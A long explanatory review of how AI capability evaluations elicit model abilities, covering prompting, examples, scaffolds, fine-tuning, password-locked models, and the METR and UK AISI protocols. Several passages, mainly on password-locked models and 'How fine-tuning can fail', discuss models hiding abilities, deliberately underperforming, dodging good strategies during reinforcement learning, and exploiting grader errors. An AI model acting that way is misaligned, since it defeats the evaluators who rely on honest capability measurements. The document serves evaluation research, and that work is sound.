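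Prompting helped Llama because it sometimes gave an answer before reasoning. Adding the dataset's examples to the prompt raised its score by 13 points, while adding only "Let's think step by step", the sentence that had greatly improved GPT-3's arithmetic, raised it by 14.

The scoring method could change results more than any of these effects. Given one dataset example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program searched its output for the dataset's answer marker, and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked for the final number.

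### Why the same examples can raise or lower a score

The effect of examples also depends on whether they stop a model from reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (November 2026), Ariel, Hadad and colleagues tested 29 open models with two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they asked for the final answer without working. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the reply and cut the model off after 16 tokens, which left no room for working.

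On GSM8K, adding five examples that showed only questions and answers lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points for requested answers and raised it by 2.87 points for forced answers.

Many models did not follow the request to show no working. Without examples, 43.7% of their answers to this request were longer than 16 tokens, and most of these long answers contained reasoning. With five examples of short answers, only 4.0% were longer than 16 tokens.

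Suppose a model gets 30% of problems right without reasoning and 70% with it, and that it reasons on a quarter of problems even when asked not to. It scores 40%. Adding five examples raises its accuracy without reasoning to 33%, but the model reasons on only 5% of problems. Its score falls to about 35%, even though its answers without reasoning improved.

Asking a model to think step by step can also seem to help little because the model already reasons without being asked. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on 398 competition maths problems with its reasoning mode switched off. When they asked for the answer alone, it still wrote long answers to 79% of the problems. Asking it to think step by step raised its score by only 2.7 points compared with asking for the answer alone, but by 16.0 points compared with forcing it to give the answer alone.

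The flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, so telling them to think step by step adds little. However, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) argues that chain-of-thought prompts still help reasoning models, partly by reducing excessive rechecking, and finds that one worked example is better than several.

When GPT-5 predicted which research ideas would succeed, reasoning effort affected its accuracy more than examples did. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 57.7% accuracy with low reasoning effort and 61.1% with high effort, both without examples. Adding three examples changed accuracy by less than a percentage point at every effort setting, and lowered it slightly at medium and high effort.

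### Where examples still help

Examples are most useful when they contain something that the instruction leaves out. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), 30 examples raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels from 76.8% to 91.3%, even though its developers advise against giving it examples. Unlike solving a maths problem, rating a review from one to five depends on an unstated convention about where customers draw the line between three stars and four, which examples can show.

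An organization's private labels pose the same difficulty. In *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), trained annotators marked nine kinds of "cognitive bias trigger" in 50 news articles. Under their rules, citing an expert counts as authority bias only if the expert's credentials take the place of evidence. Six frontier models tended to mark authority bias whenever an expert appeared, and on average found it in 30 articles, compared with 19 in the reference labels.

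Giving the models three or ten examples narrowed their gap with the annotators but did not close it. The best model scored 0.22 at locating the relevant passages, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two annotators agreed with each other at 0.50. Ten examples are probably too few to convey nine rules and their exceptions.

Examples can also help with unusual inputs, though not for every model. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) found that 16 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 52.2% to 73.5% on a difficult set of questions about materials-science images. Qwen2.5-VL-32B got notably worse with examples on the same benchmark.

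Weaker models often gain more from examples, probably because they are less likely to understand the task from the instruction. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested reasoning from generalizations that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Examples added 25 points for Claude 3 Haiku and 16 for an early version of GPT-4o, but did little for most of the strongest models and lowered Claude 3 Opus's score by almost 7 points.

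This is only a tendency. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), the best number of examples ranged from zero to eight across five models on the same task. Two examples raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowered the score of the larger Llama 3.3 70B by 0.27. But the small Gemini model was already good at the task, and its score changed little. On logic puzzles set in worlds with altered rules, *Absurd World* (2026) found that examples hurt nearly every model. A version of DeepSeek-R1 solved all the puzzles without examples and between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules.

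Models can now read prompts containing hundreds of examples. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) tested such prompts with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on six tests of 200 questions each.

| Prompt | Average over six tests | Arithmetic | Fact checking | Yes-or-no reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 74.5% | 54.5% | 80.5% | 90.0% |
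| 100 examples | 76.9% | 62.5% | 81.5% | 88.5% |
| 200 examples | 77.8% | 60.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| 300 examples | 76.9% | 58.5% | 85.5% | 88.0% |
| The 5 most similar of 300 examples | 78.3% | 66.0% | 86.5% | 87.5% |

Five well-chosen examples did at least as well on average as hundreds of fixed ones and used a small fraction of the tokens. The arithmetic gain may not carry over to ordinary use, because the prompts told the model to output only the letter of its answer. Ariel and colleagues' results suggest that examples are most useful when a model cannot reason before answering.

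Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the best and second-best methods on any test where they could compare them. But both methods usually used examples, so we can't tell from this whether examples are better than none.

### Polite requests and expert roles

Much popular advice about prompting recommends particular phrases. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested some of these phrases on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They asked each of the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond 100 times with each prompt.

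Meincke and colleagues found that changing "Please answer the following question" to "I order you to answer the following question" had large effects on some individual questions. GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with the polite version on one question, and 63 points less often on another. They selected these as the largest differences among 198 questions, but chance is unlikely to produce gaps of that size in 100 attempts. The effects mostly cancelled out over the whole test, and only one of six overall comparisons between the two phrases was statistically significant.

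An instruction about the answer's format had a more consistent effect. Removing it cut the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 attempts by 8.6 percentage points. The share it got right in more than half of its attempts hardly changed, so the instruction made the model more reliable without giving it many new correct answers.

Telling models to act as experts did not consistently improve their accuracy either, and sometimes reduced it. This result comes from a test of six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*.

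Users can ignore such phrases, since nobody can predict which questions they will help with. The phrases can still matter for misuse, because someone trying to misuse a model needs only one prompt that works.

### Popular coding scaffolds against simple ones

By 2026, developers had put a great deal of work into programming scaffolds, which might make them much better than a researcher's simple loop. In February 2026, METR compared two of them, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with its own default scaffolds.

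The comparison used METR's time horizon, which estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's ReAct scaffold, the model repeatedly takes an action and sees the result. In its Triframe scaffold, the model suggests a strategy, generates several actions and rates them before carrying one out. Claude Code and Codex have much longer prompts, which include instructions to keep to-do lists on long tasks, and Claude Code can start additional agents to search or plan.

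METR checked whether the differences could be due to chance by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample from the results and recalculating the scores. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results don't show that METR's scaffolds were better, but there is also no sign that the commercial ones have a large advantage.

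METR suspected that Claude Code might need more than the 8 million tokens it had allowed per task, but raising the limit to 32 million barely changed the estimated time horizon. The test conditions more likely explain the agents' results. People usually check on Claude Code and Codex as they work. METR's agents had no user, yet GPT-5 in Codex often ended with offers such as committing its changes if the user wanted. METR also didn't test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had made for Codex, which might have done better.

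Other coding scaffolds show a similar pattern in success rates but not in token use. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (ICML 2026), Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, under three open-source scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. For the same model, success rates under any two scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 points. Eight points is about four tasks, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. However, tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

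### When the scaffold makes a large difference

Larger gaps in accuracy do occur with recent models. Starace's GAIA study, which found the 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7, also tested a prediction, made in advance, that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The table gives the percentage-point gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds, excluding runs spoiled by the software fault.

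| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Within the Claude family, the prediction held only on the easier questions. However, the scaffolds differed in their tools as well as in how they organized the work. Starace notes that the simple ReAct scaffold gave models a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds gave them a search tool and a text editor. For Opus, the two planning scaffolds had nearly the same estimated advantage over ReAct, so the tools they shared may explain much of that advantage.

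How a scaffold organizes the work can matter by itself, though. Haiku answered only 22.6% of the easier questions correctly when it had to write a complete plan and then follow it, far below its score in the other planning scaffold with the same tools. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off. Making a model write a plan may partly replace the missing reasoning, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

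A missing tool can lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's. Suppose 30% of the tasks in a test are impossible without a certain tool, and that with the tool, the strong model would solve 80% of both these tasks and the rest, and the weak model 30% of both. Without the tool, the strong model's score falls 24 points, from 80% to 56%, while the weak model's falls only 9, from 30% to 21%, because the weak model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. This could be part of why Opus gained so much on the harder questions. It doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 did almost as well with the simple scaffold, which had different tools.

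The size of a scaffold effect therefore depends as much on the weaker scaffold as on the better one. When METR first ran LangChain's ReAct in 2024, it performed very poorly until METR added code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran too long. Fixing faults like these can improve performance hugely, but scaffolds that already have working tools and sensible limits have much less to gain. Claude Code, Codex and METR's scaffolds all had these already.

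Gundlach, Brown and colleagues give the same warning about their own results in *Just a Wrapper?*. They compared scaffolds for 18 models using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both accuracy and cost. Most of the scaffolds built for a particular benchmark beat a general one that required the model to write Python code for every action, even web searches. At best, switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. But they point out that a different baseline would have produced different gains, and that scaffolds built for one benchmark may not work well elsewhere.

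Some of these scaffolds helped every model and others helped only some. On ScienceAgentBench, a self-debugging scaffold consistently made models both cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a specialized research scaffold improved some models and hurt others. The rankings under GAIA's two scaffolds had a Kendall correlation, τ, of 0.17. Without ties, the chance that two randomly chosen models keep their order is

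(1 + τ)/2 = (1 + 0.17)/2 ≈ 58%,

only a little better than a coin toss.

Claude models did exceptionally well with Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, one of the leaderboard's tests. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may train its models inside that scaffold, which would give the combination an advantage that outsiders couldn't easily copy. METR's result with Opus 4.5 suggests that any such advantage doesn't extend to all long tasks.

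Older models could also gain a lot from more elaborate elicitation on software repair. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with limited elicitation and 62.2% with much more. That gain is far larger than the differences of up to 15% that Epoch AI found between scaffolds for later models on the same test. Newer training may have reduced the need for a good scaffold, but the studies compared different scaffolds, so they can't show by how much.

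When a test limits tokens, differences in token use can also lead to differences in score. Suppose a model can solve 40% of tasks with either of two scaffolds, but each success takes 50,000 tokens with the first and 2 million with the second. Under METR's 2026 limit of 8 million tokens, both scaffolds would score 40%. Under its 2024 limit of 500,000, the second would score zero, and a tester who saw only that result might conclude that the model couldn't do the tasks.

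## When does fine-tuning elicit more than prompting?

Unlike prompting and scaffolding, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A tester who can change the weights can train the model briefly on tasks like those in the test. This can bring out abilities that prompting misses, especially when the answers are long and the tester has a few good examples. But it can also teach the model the ability it was meant to reveal, and it fails when the examples or the grading are poor.

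### Training on some tasks and testing on others

Fine-tuning for elicitation has three steps:

1. The tester splits the tasks into a training set and a test set.
2. The model trains on the training set. It may learn from demonstrations, which are good answers from people or another model. Or it may learn from its own graded attempts, through reinforcement learning.
3. The tester gives the trained model the test tasks, which it has not seen before.

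Suppose the tester somehow knows the best score the model could reach. The share of the gap that fine-tuning recovered is then

share recovered = (*S*ₜ − *S*₀) / (*S*ₘ − *S*₀),

where *S*₀ is the score before training, *S*ₜ the score after it and *S*ₘ the best possible score. If a model scores 15% before training and 49% after it, and could reach 55%, fine-tuning recovered 34 of 40 points, or 85%. If a better prompt had reached only 27%, prompting would have recovered 30%.

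The share is less precise than the scores. With 200 test tasks, a score of 49% has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 points either way, so the share could range from 68% to 102%, even if the other two scores are exact. Nobody knows *S*ₘ for an ordinary model, so the formula is mostly useful in experiments where researchers have hidden an ability themselves.

### Elicited or taught?

Testing on new tasks stops a model from scoring well by memorising answers, but the model may still have learned the skill in training.

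*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) counts an ability as the model's own if some reasonable prompt brings it out, excluding prompts that supply the ability. For example, a prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. Training data needs a similar limit, because three translated sentences show a model what to do, while fifty thousand come closer to supplying the ability.

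One way to set the limit is to measure the information a model takes in during training, as Donoway and colleagues do with excess description length. Another is to restrict how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of a performance gap. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 200 bytes, too little to store much chemistry, so most of what such training brings out must already have been in the model.

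*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) turns this idea into a test. The tester trains a random fraction of the weights, usually for 100 steps, and divides the resulting score by the score after training all of them. For example, a suspect model might score 32 with one weight in a thousand trained and 40 with all of them trained, a ratio of 0.8. If a similar model without the behaviour scores 8 and 40, its ratio is 0.2, and the suspect probably had the behaviour before this training. The suspect might instead learn faster in general, so the method includes other behaviours as controls. Its main weakness is that testers can't be sure the comparison model lacks the behaviour.

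The distinction hardly matters if the threat is a group with the model's weights and enough solved problems to teach it the skill anyway.

### Using a prompt while fine-tuning

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, compared fine-tuning with a prompt to fine-tuning without one, and found that the prompt was often worth hundreds of training examples. This well-known result is easy to mistake for a comparison of prompting with fine-tuning. They used RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million weights. To fine-tune without a prompt, they added a new, untrained layer that turned the model's internal state into a label. To fine-tune with one, they put each text into a question and trained the model to fill in an answer such as "yes" or "no".

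They then measured how many more examples the new layer needed to reach the same accuracy. If it needs 1,000 examples to reach 80% and the prompted model needs 300, the prompt is worth 700 examples at that level. The table averages this difference over the accuracy levels that both methods reached. The last column shows the results when random first names replaced the answer words.

| Task | Value of the prompt, in examples | Value with random names as answers |
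|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3,506 | 3,355 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 752 | 453 |
| RTE (like MNLI, but smaller) | 282 | −122 |
| CB (like MNLI, with 250 examples) | 90 | 12 |
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning twice?) | −424 | −70 |

With plenty of data, the model learned that a random name meant "yes". On CB it had too little data to learn this, and most of the prompt's value disappeared. A tester with few examples should therefore fine-tune with a sensible prompt, or the result may understate what the model can do.

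### The same examples in the prompt or in training

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, using 20 to 70 examples for each of nine datasets. They fine-tuned T0, the early instruction-tuned model, by training a small set of multipliers that scale its activations. The comparison models received their examples in the prompt.

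| Model | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| T5, the base model for T0 (11 billion weights) | Examples in the prompt | 49.6% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | Examples in the prompt | 66.6% |
| T0 (11 billion) | Instruction only | 66.9% |
| T0 (11 billion) | Fine-tuned on the examples | 72.4% |

Fine-tuned T0 beat GPT-3, a model 16 times its size, by almost 6 points. But T0 already matched GPT-3 without any examples, so earlier instruction tuning had made up for the difference in size. Fine-tuning added 5.5 points to T0's score, while putting examples in the prompt lowered it. Training on one dataset took about half an hour and $2 of computing, and each question then needed less than a thousandth of the computation that GPT-3 needed to read its long prompt. Liu and colleagues used the same settings for every task, which avoided the hidden tuning on extra data that had inflated some earlier few-shot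 results.

Mosbach et al. (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, made the comparison fairer by using the same base models for both methods. They took OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion weights and gave them 16 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They tested the models on similar sentences and on HANS, a harder set built to defeat the word-matching shortcut that had inflated BERT's scores.

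Fine-tuning and prompting did about equally well on sentences similar to the examples. On HANS, fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter model beat prompting it by 11 points when the examples came from RTE and by 8 when they came from MNLI. But with the largest model, fine-tuning was 2 points worse than prompting for one set of examples and equal to it for the other.

Mosbach and colleagues still conclude that fine-tuning beat prompting with the largest model too. This seems to rest on results where they chose, from each training run, the version of the model that scored best on the hard test itself. They show that 50 of the hard questions are enough to choose well, but a tester who has 50 such questions could also train on them or put them in a prompt.

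### Why other comparisons disagree

Many earlier studies had reported that prompting worked better than fine-tuning on unfamiliar questions. Mosbach and colleagues point out that some of them compared prompting GPT-3 with fine-tuning a model 500 times smaller. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, add that some studies favouring prompting had fine-tuned for only one to five passes through the examples. Mosbach and colleagues used 40. Other studies gave fine-tuning more examples than prompting, which put prompting at a disadvantage.

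The comparison between fine-tuning and prompting also depends on how the examples are chosen. In *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (2022), prompting with carefully chosen examples beat fine-tuning on three tasks. Careful selection helped prompting but not fine-tuning, so random examples would have made prompting look worse.

But unequal conditions don't explain everything. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting and fine-tuning on the same material with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and prompting did clearly better. One experiment used facts about fictional celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The test gave the description and asked for the name. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After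 ordinary fine-tuning it scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing among the four names, because it kept choosing names it had practised writing during training.

Fine-tuning did much better when the researchers first had a model write out what followed from the training material, including the reversed facts, and then trained on those statements too. It came close to prompting on the celebrities and often beat it on made-up facts about categories of animals and objects. Prompting's advantage was smaller on the made-up facts, and it almost disappeared on questions about categories that the material barely described.

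The celebrities were fictional, so no model could have known about them beforehand. Lampinen and colleagues therefore compared two ways of teaching models new facts, whereas Mosbach and colleagues used a task that their larger models already partly knew. Putting a useful manual in the prompt may work better than training on it, but that is little evidence about which method is better at uncovering a hidden skill.

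Ghosh and colleagues also tested learning, but with patterns instead of facts. They invented languages with simple grammars, such as one in which a symbol could become either "3 1" or "1 2 3". They gave eighteen open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, between 1 and 1,024 strings from a language, either in the prompt or as training data. A model did well if it gave valid new strings a higher probability than invalid ones. This avoids comparing raw probabilities, which a long prompt can shift for reasons unrelated to learning.

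Fine-tuning did better than prompting on new strings from the same language, though prompting came close in some models. On different languages the two methods performed equally well, and both worked only when the new language was close to the original. Prompting results also varied with the model's size and family and with the tokens used in the strings, while fine-tuning results stayed similar. Prompting is therefore the riskier method for this sort of task when the model is unfamiliar.

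### Prompts that learn from practice

All these comparisons used fixed examples in the prompt, but a program can also improve the prompt itself. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) ran a prompt on a few training tasks, then had a language model rewrite the instructions using a record of the attempts and any feedback, such as error messages. The program kept the new prompt if it scored better than the old one. To avoid getting stuck on one approach, it kept a pool of prompts that each did best on some tasks.

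Across six tasks, the resulting prompts beat reinforcement learning by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with as little as one thirty-fifth of the attempts. Reinforcement learning uses only a score from each attempt, so it is not surprising that a method that also uses the error messages learns faster. The reinforcement learning run used 24,000 attempts, while some recent runs use hundreds of thousands, so longer training might have changed the result.

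These prompts can also teach the model. One of them, for a document search system, grew from a single sentence to a page of advice. One piece of advice was to search for the wider region next if the question is about that region but a document gives the population of a small parish. A page like that is better than the original prompt partly because it contains lessons from the training tasks.

### Hidden abilities with a known answer

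Two studies avoided the doubt about whether fine-tuning had taught the ability by starting from models whose best score was known. The researchers had trained each model to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. The score with the password is *S*ₘ in the formula above, and the score without it is *S*₀. The studies then measured how much of the gap between the two scores an elicitation method recovers without the password.

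Greenblatt and colleagues did this with models of about 7 billion weights, which performed like much weaker models unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers set aside 30% of the problems for elicitation and 20% for testing.

| Task | Source of demonstrations | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | GPT-4 | Close to the score with the password |
| Competition maths | GPT-4 | Close to the score with the password |
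| Explaining what is wrong with some code | Reference explanations | Large gain, but well short of the score with the password |
| MMLU exam questions | Correct answers | Close to the score with the password |

On the first three tasks, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than 4. A model can't learn to program from four examples, so fine-tuning was eliciting an ability it already had. MMLU took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer contains less information than a whole solution (at most 2 bits for a choice among four letters) and is easier to memorise.

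The demonstrations didn't have to cover everything in the test. Training on one area of maths restored performance in the others, and training on code could restore maths in a model with both abilities hidden. This usually worked even when each area had its own password, though those locks were weaker. Results on MMLU varied by subject.

Testers can check whether fine-tuning taught a model an ability or elicited one it already had by training it in one area and testing it in another. Programming examples can't teach a model much geometry, so if training on them raises its geometry score a lot, the model could probably already do the geometry. If the score doesn't rise, the model may still have the ability.

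In *The Elicitation Game*, prompting was enough to recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, even from a new kind of model that made them harder to recover. On code, only fine-tuning worked for that model. Steering, which directly adjusts a model's internal activity, failed on the multiple-choice questions. Combining techniques seemed to help, but the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

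The two studies differ on how hard it is to unlock a model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. But Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their MMLU model to answer badly even when the prompt included a solved example, and they acknowledge that their models are not a fair test of prompting.

Hidden abilities in ordinary models may also not come back so easily. In a toy experiment with very small models, those that had learned the password rule from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that had learned it in later training. In one check, training on weak answers slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks, so some of the locks were slightly weak, but the effect was much too small to explain the main results.

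### When testers can grade answers but not write them

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, scoring correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. It recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining errors, but did worse on maths. Without the password, the maths model behaved like a very weak one, so it found few correct solutions to learn from.

One of their methods depends on how often the model can already solve the problems. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote a solution to each of 640 problems and then trained on the best 64. If it solves 10% of problems, it produces 64 correct solutions on average, enough to fill the training set. At 1%, only about 6 of the 64 are correct, but that is still ten times the model's usual rate, so training pushes it toward correct solutions. At 0.01%, about 94% of rounds contain no correct solutions, so the model usually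 trains only on incorrect ones.

Reinforcement learning often reached high scores in fewer steps when the researchers first trained the model on a few demonstrations of middling quality.

### How fine-tuning can fail

Fine-tuning can correct a weakness only if the weakness shows up during training and training penalises it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay by the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, describes ways either condition can fail.

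Suppose a tester has ten dangerous tasks, and the model underperforms on one of the ten. If the tester trains the model on five tasks and tests it on the other five, that task will be in the test set half the time, and training may not fix the underperformance. More varied training tasks would help, but the closer they are to the test tasks, the more likely the model is to learn the skill from them. Testers therefore risk either missing a skill the model already has or teaching it a new one. When the aim is to rule out a danger, it seems better to train on similar tasks and accept that the score may be too high.

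Poor demonstrations break the second condition, because training then penalises a model for doing better than its examples. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model. The trained models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their scores with the password, however many answers they were trained on. The researchers point out that this result weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

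Even correct demonstrations can be hard to copy. On the code-explanation task, fine-tuning on the reference explanations left the locked model well below its score with the password, but fine-tuning on explanations from the strong model it had learned to imitate brought it very close to that score. Human demonstrations may have the same problem. Redwood Research notes that in one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training an agent to work the way people do might therefore make it worse.

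Reinforcement learning doesn't rely on imitation, but it requires graders who can recognise good work. If they can't, training may teach the model to exploit their errors. Graders can compensate for a while by taking more time, such as a week to judge what a model produced in five minutes, but this becomes harder as models become more capable than they are.

Other failures can happen even with good examples and good grading:

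- **Too few examples.** Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough. Redwood Research expects a simple habit, such as refusing, to need very few.
- **Rare failures.** A model that underperforms on one task in a thousand loses almost nothing in training, so the habit may survive. This matters if a single success would be dangerous.
- **Skills that training can't reach.** A model might learn on the job over a month because it had learned to do so over days. Developers may have no practical way to train on month-long tasks.
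- **Deliberate underperformance.** A model that holds back in tests might also avoid trying its best strategies during reinforcement learning, so that training never rewards them. Testers can suggest strategies and check that the model carries them out.

Developers can look for some of these problems by hiding an ability in a similar model and checking whether their method recovers it. But they can only hide abilities they already know how to bring out, so the check can't cover abilities that nobody has yet elicited.

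## How should capability evaluations elicit abilities now?

Before choosing prompts, testers have to decide which version of a model to test. A developer may have the base model, the version it plans to release, and a helpful-only version. These versions can score very differently on the same test.

### Base model or helpful-only model?

Training on human preferences may hide abilities without removing them, as training a model to refuse does. If trainers rewarded a chess program for making them work hard and penalised it whenever it beat them, it would learn to lose narrowly, and its record would understate how well it could play. The base model has had no such training, so testing it as well seems a sensible precaution.

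However, losing narrowly takes skill, so the training may also have made the program stronger, and testing the earlier version would not reveal any such improvement.

The main objection is that tuning is unlikely to hide abilities such as writing software and finishing long tasks, because developers train models to do these things for customers. Tuning is more likely to hide abilities in areas such as weapons and cybercrime, where developers train models to refuse, but a small amount of fine-tuning can probably undo the refusal training. Base models also do badly on long tasks, as GPT-4's base model did in METR's 2024 experiment. Modern scaffolds don't suit early models either. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated results for 14 of 33 models and left out others partly because models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed significant changes to how the scaffold calls tools.

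People who make this objection usually propose testing a helpful-only model instead, because it has learned to carry out tasks but not to refuse them. But the developer then has to create a model that will help with anything, which somebody could steal or misuse.

For agent tasks, the helpful-only model is clearly the better choice. For short questions, testers can also run the base model with little extra effort and keep the higher score. A helpful-only model still answers in a chat format, and the chess experiments with GPT-4o showed that a chat format alone can hide a skill. Outside testers need the developer to give them access to either model. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends giving them at least a helpful-only model, without the filters applied while it runs.

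### How METR sorts failures

METR (2024) published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without testers having to do all that work. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, still refers readers to METR's protocol, among others, for designing agent tests.

Testers start by fine-tuning the model at least enough to follow instructions, use tools and work as an agent. They give it the best scaffold available, which must at least let it reason in writing, run commands and handle tasks too long to fit in its prompt. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that scores highest.

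Testers then practise on a set of development tasks. They look for the most important causes of failure, fix what they can and repeat. They can stop after dealing with all the major causes, or after dealing with the top five if new kinds of failure keep appearing. Only then do they run the test tasks, where they treat failures in three ways:

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment on the test tasks |
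|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix it and rerun, continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Let the failure stand, after trying to fix such failures on the development tasks |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or let it stand after a reasonable attempt to fix it on the development tasks |

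A model's habit counts as a spurious cause of failure if the mistake recurs in the same direction and an attentive person without special knowledge could spot and correct it. For example, a model that always underestimates a task's difficulty has a habit that training can probably remove, while a model that sometimes underestimates and sometimes overestimates it may lack judgement. METR's list of spurious failures also includes waiting for a person's approval when no one is there, which is close to what GPT-5 did in Codex when it ended its runs with offers to continue.

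Counting a spurious failure as a success can overstate what the model can do. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 tasks and completes 45 of the other 90. Counting the refusals as successes gives 55%. If the refused tasks are no harder than the rest, rerunning them without the refusals would give about 50%. Rerunning is therefore better whenever it is feasible.

METR says that a small, experienced team should be able to do this work within a month, but that finding and correcting failures takes a lot of labour. It also warns that misclassifying failures can make the score too high or too low. When it published the guidelines, METR had not run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups. It called the recommendations informed guesses.

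### How a small fault can move a model across a threshold

METR's accompanying protocol shows why these faults matter so much. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person with the right expertise. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and each level covers tasks four times as long as the one before, up to 256 hours at the top of level 6. If *p*ₗ is the model's average success rate at level *l*, then

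*L* = Σ *p*ₗ and *H* = 4ᴸ/60,

where *H* is the model's horizon in hours. In one of METR's examples, a model's success rates from level 0 upwards are 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, followed by zeros. They add up to 3.34, so the horizon is about 1.7 hours.

If a fault in the scaffold then spoils one in eight successful runs at every level, the total falls to 2.92 and the horizon to about 57 minutes. In 2024, METR thought a model with a horizon of less than an hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, so this fault would have made a model above that threshold appear to fall below it. Leading models passed that threshold long ago, but any threshold on this scale has the same weakness, because losing half a level from the total halves the measured horizon.

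Random variation can also move a model's score across a threshold. Under METR's protocol, if the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, testers either rerun every task until the interval no longer includes it, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. A developer who wants to call a model safe therefore has the burden of proof.

The last check is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the result. Testers have to declare that they know of no easy way to raise it dramatically. They don't have to rule out that someone trying 100 strategies would find one that works, since nobody could honestly promise that. METR suggests testing the declaration afterwards by asking another team to beat the score. Developers can also run the whole procedure on a password-locked model, where they know what result it should reach.

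### The UK institute's checklist

In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a checklist its teams use for elicitation experiments. The checklist has a narrower purpose than METR's guidelines. Researchers use it to test each elicitation technique, which requires a baseline for comparison, a plan for analysing the results, and a pilot study.

A pilot can save a lot of money. If a new tool crashes on about one task in ten, 20 trial runs will probably reveal the fault before the team pays for 2,000. The baseline matters because a model that scores 60% with a new scaffold may have scored 58% without it, and a team with no baseline would credit the scaffold with the whole result.

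The checklist also covers keeping test material out of training, designing prompts and scaffolds, fixing obvious failures, and trying prompting techniques that might help. Researchers report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked, so that other teams don't repeat the failures. AISI treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms, which seems right given how often a prompt that improves one model's performance lowers another's.

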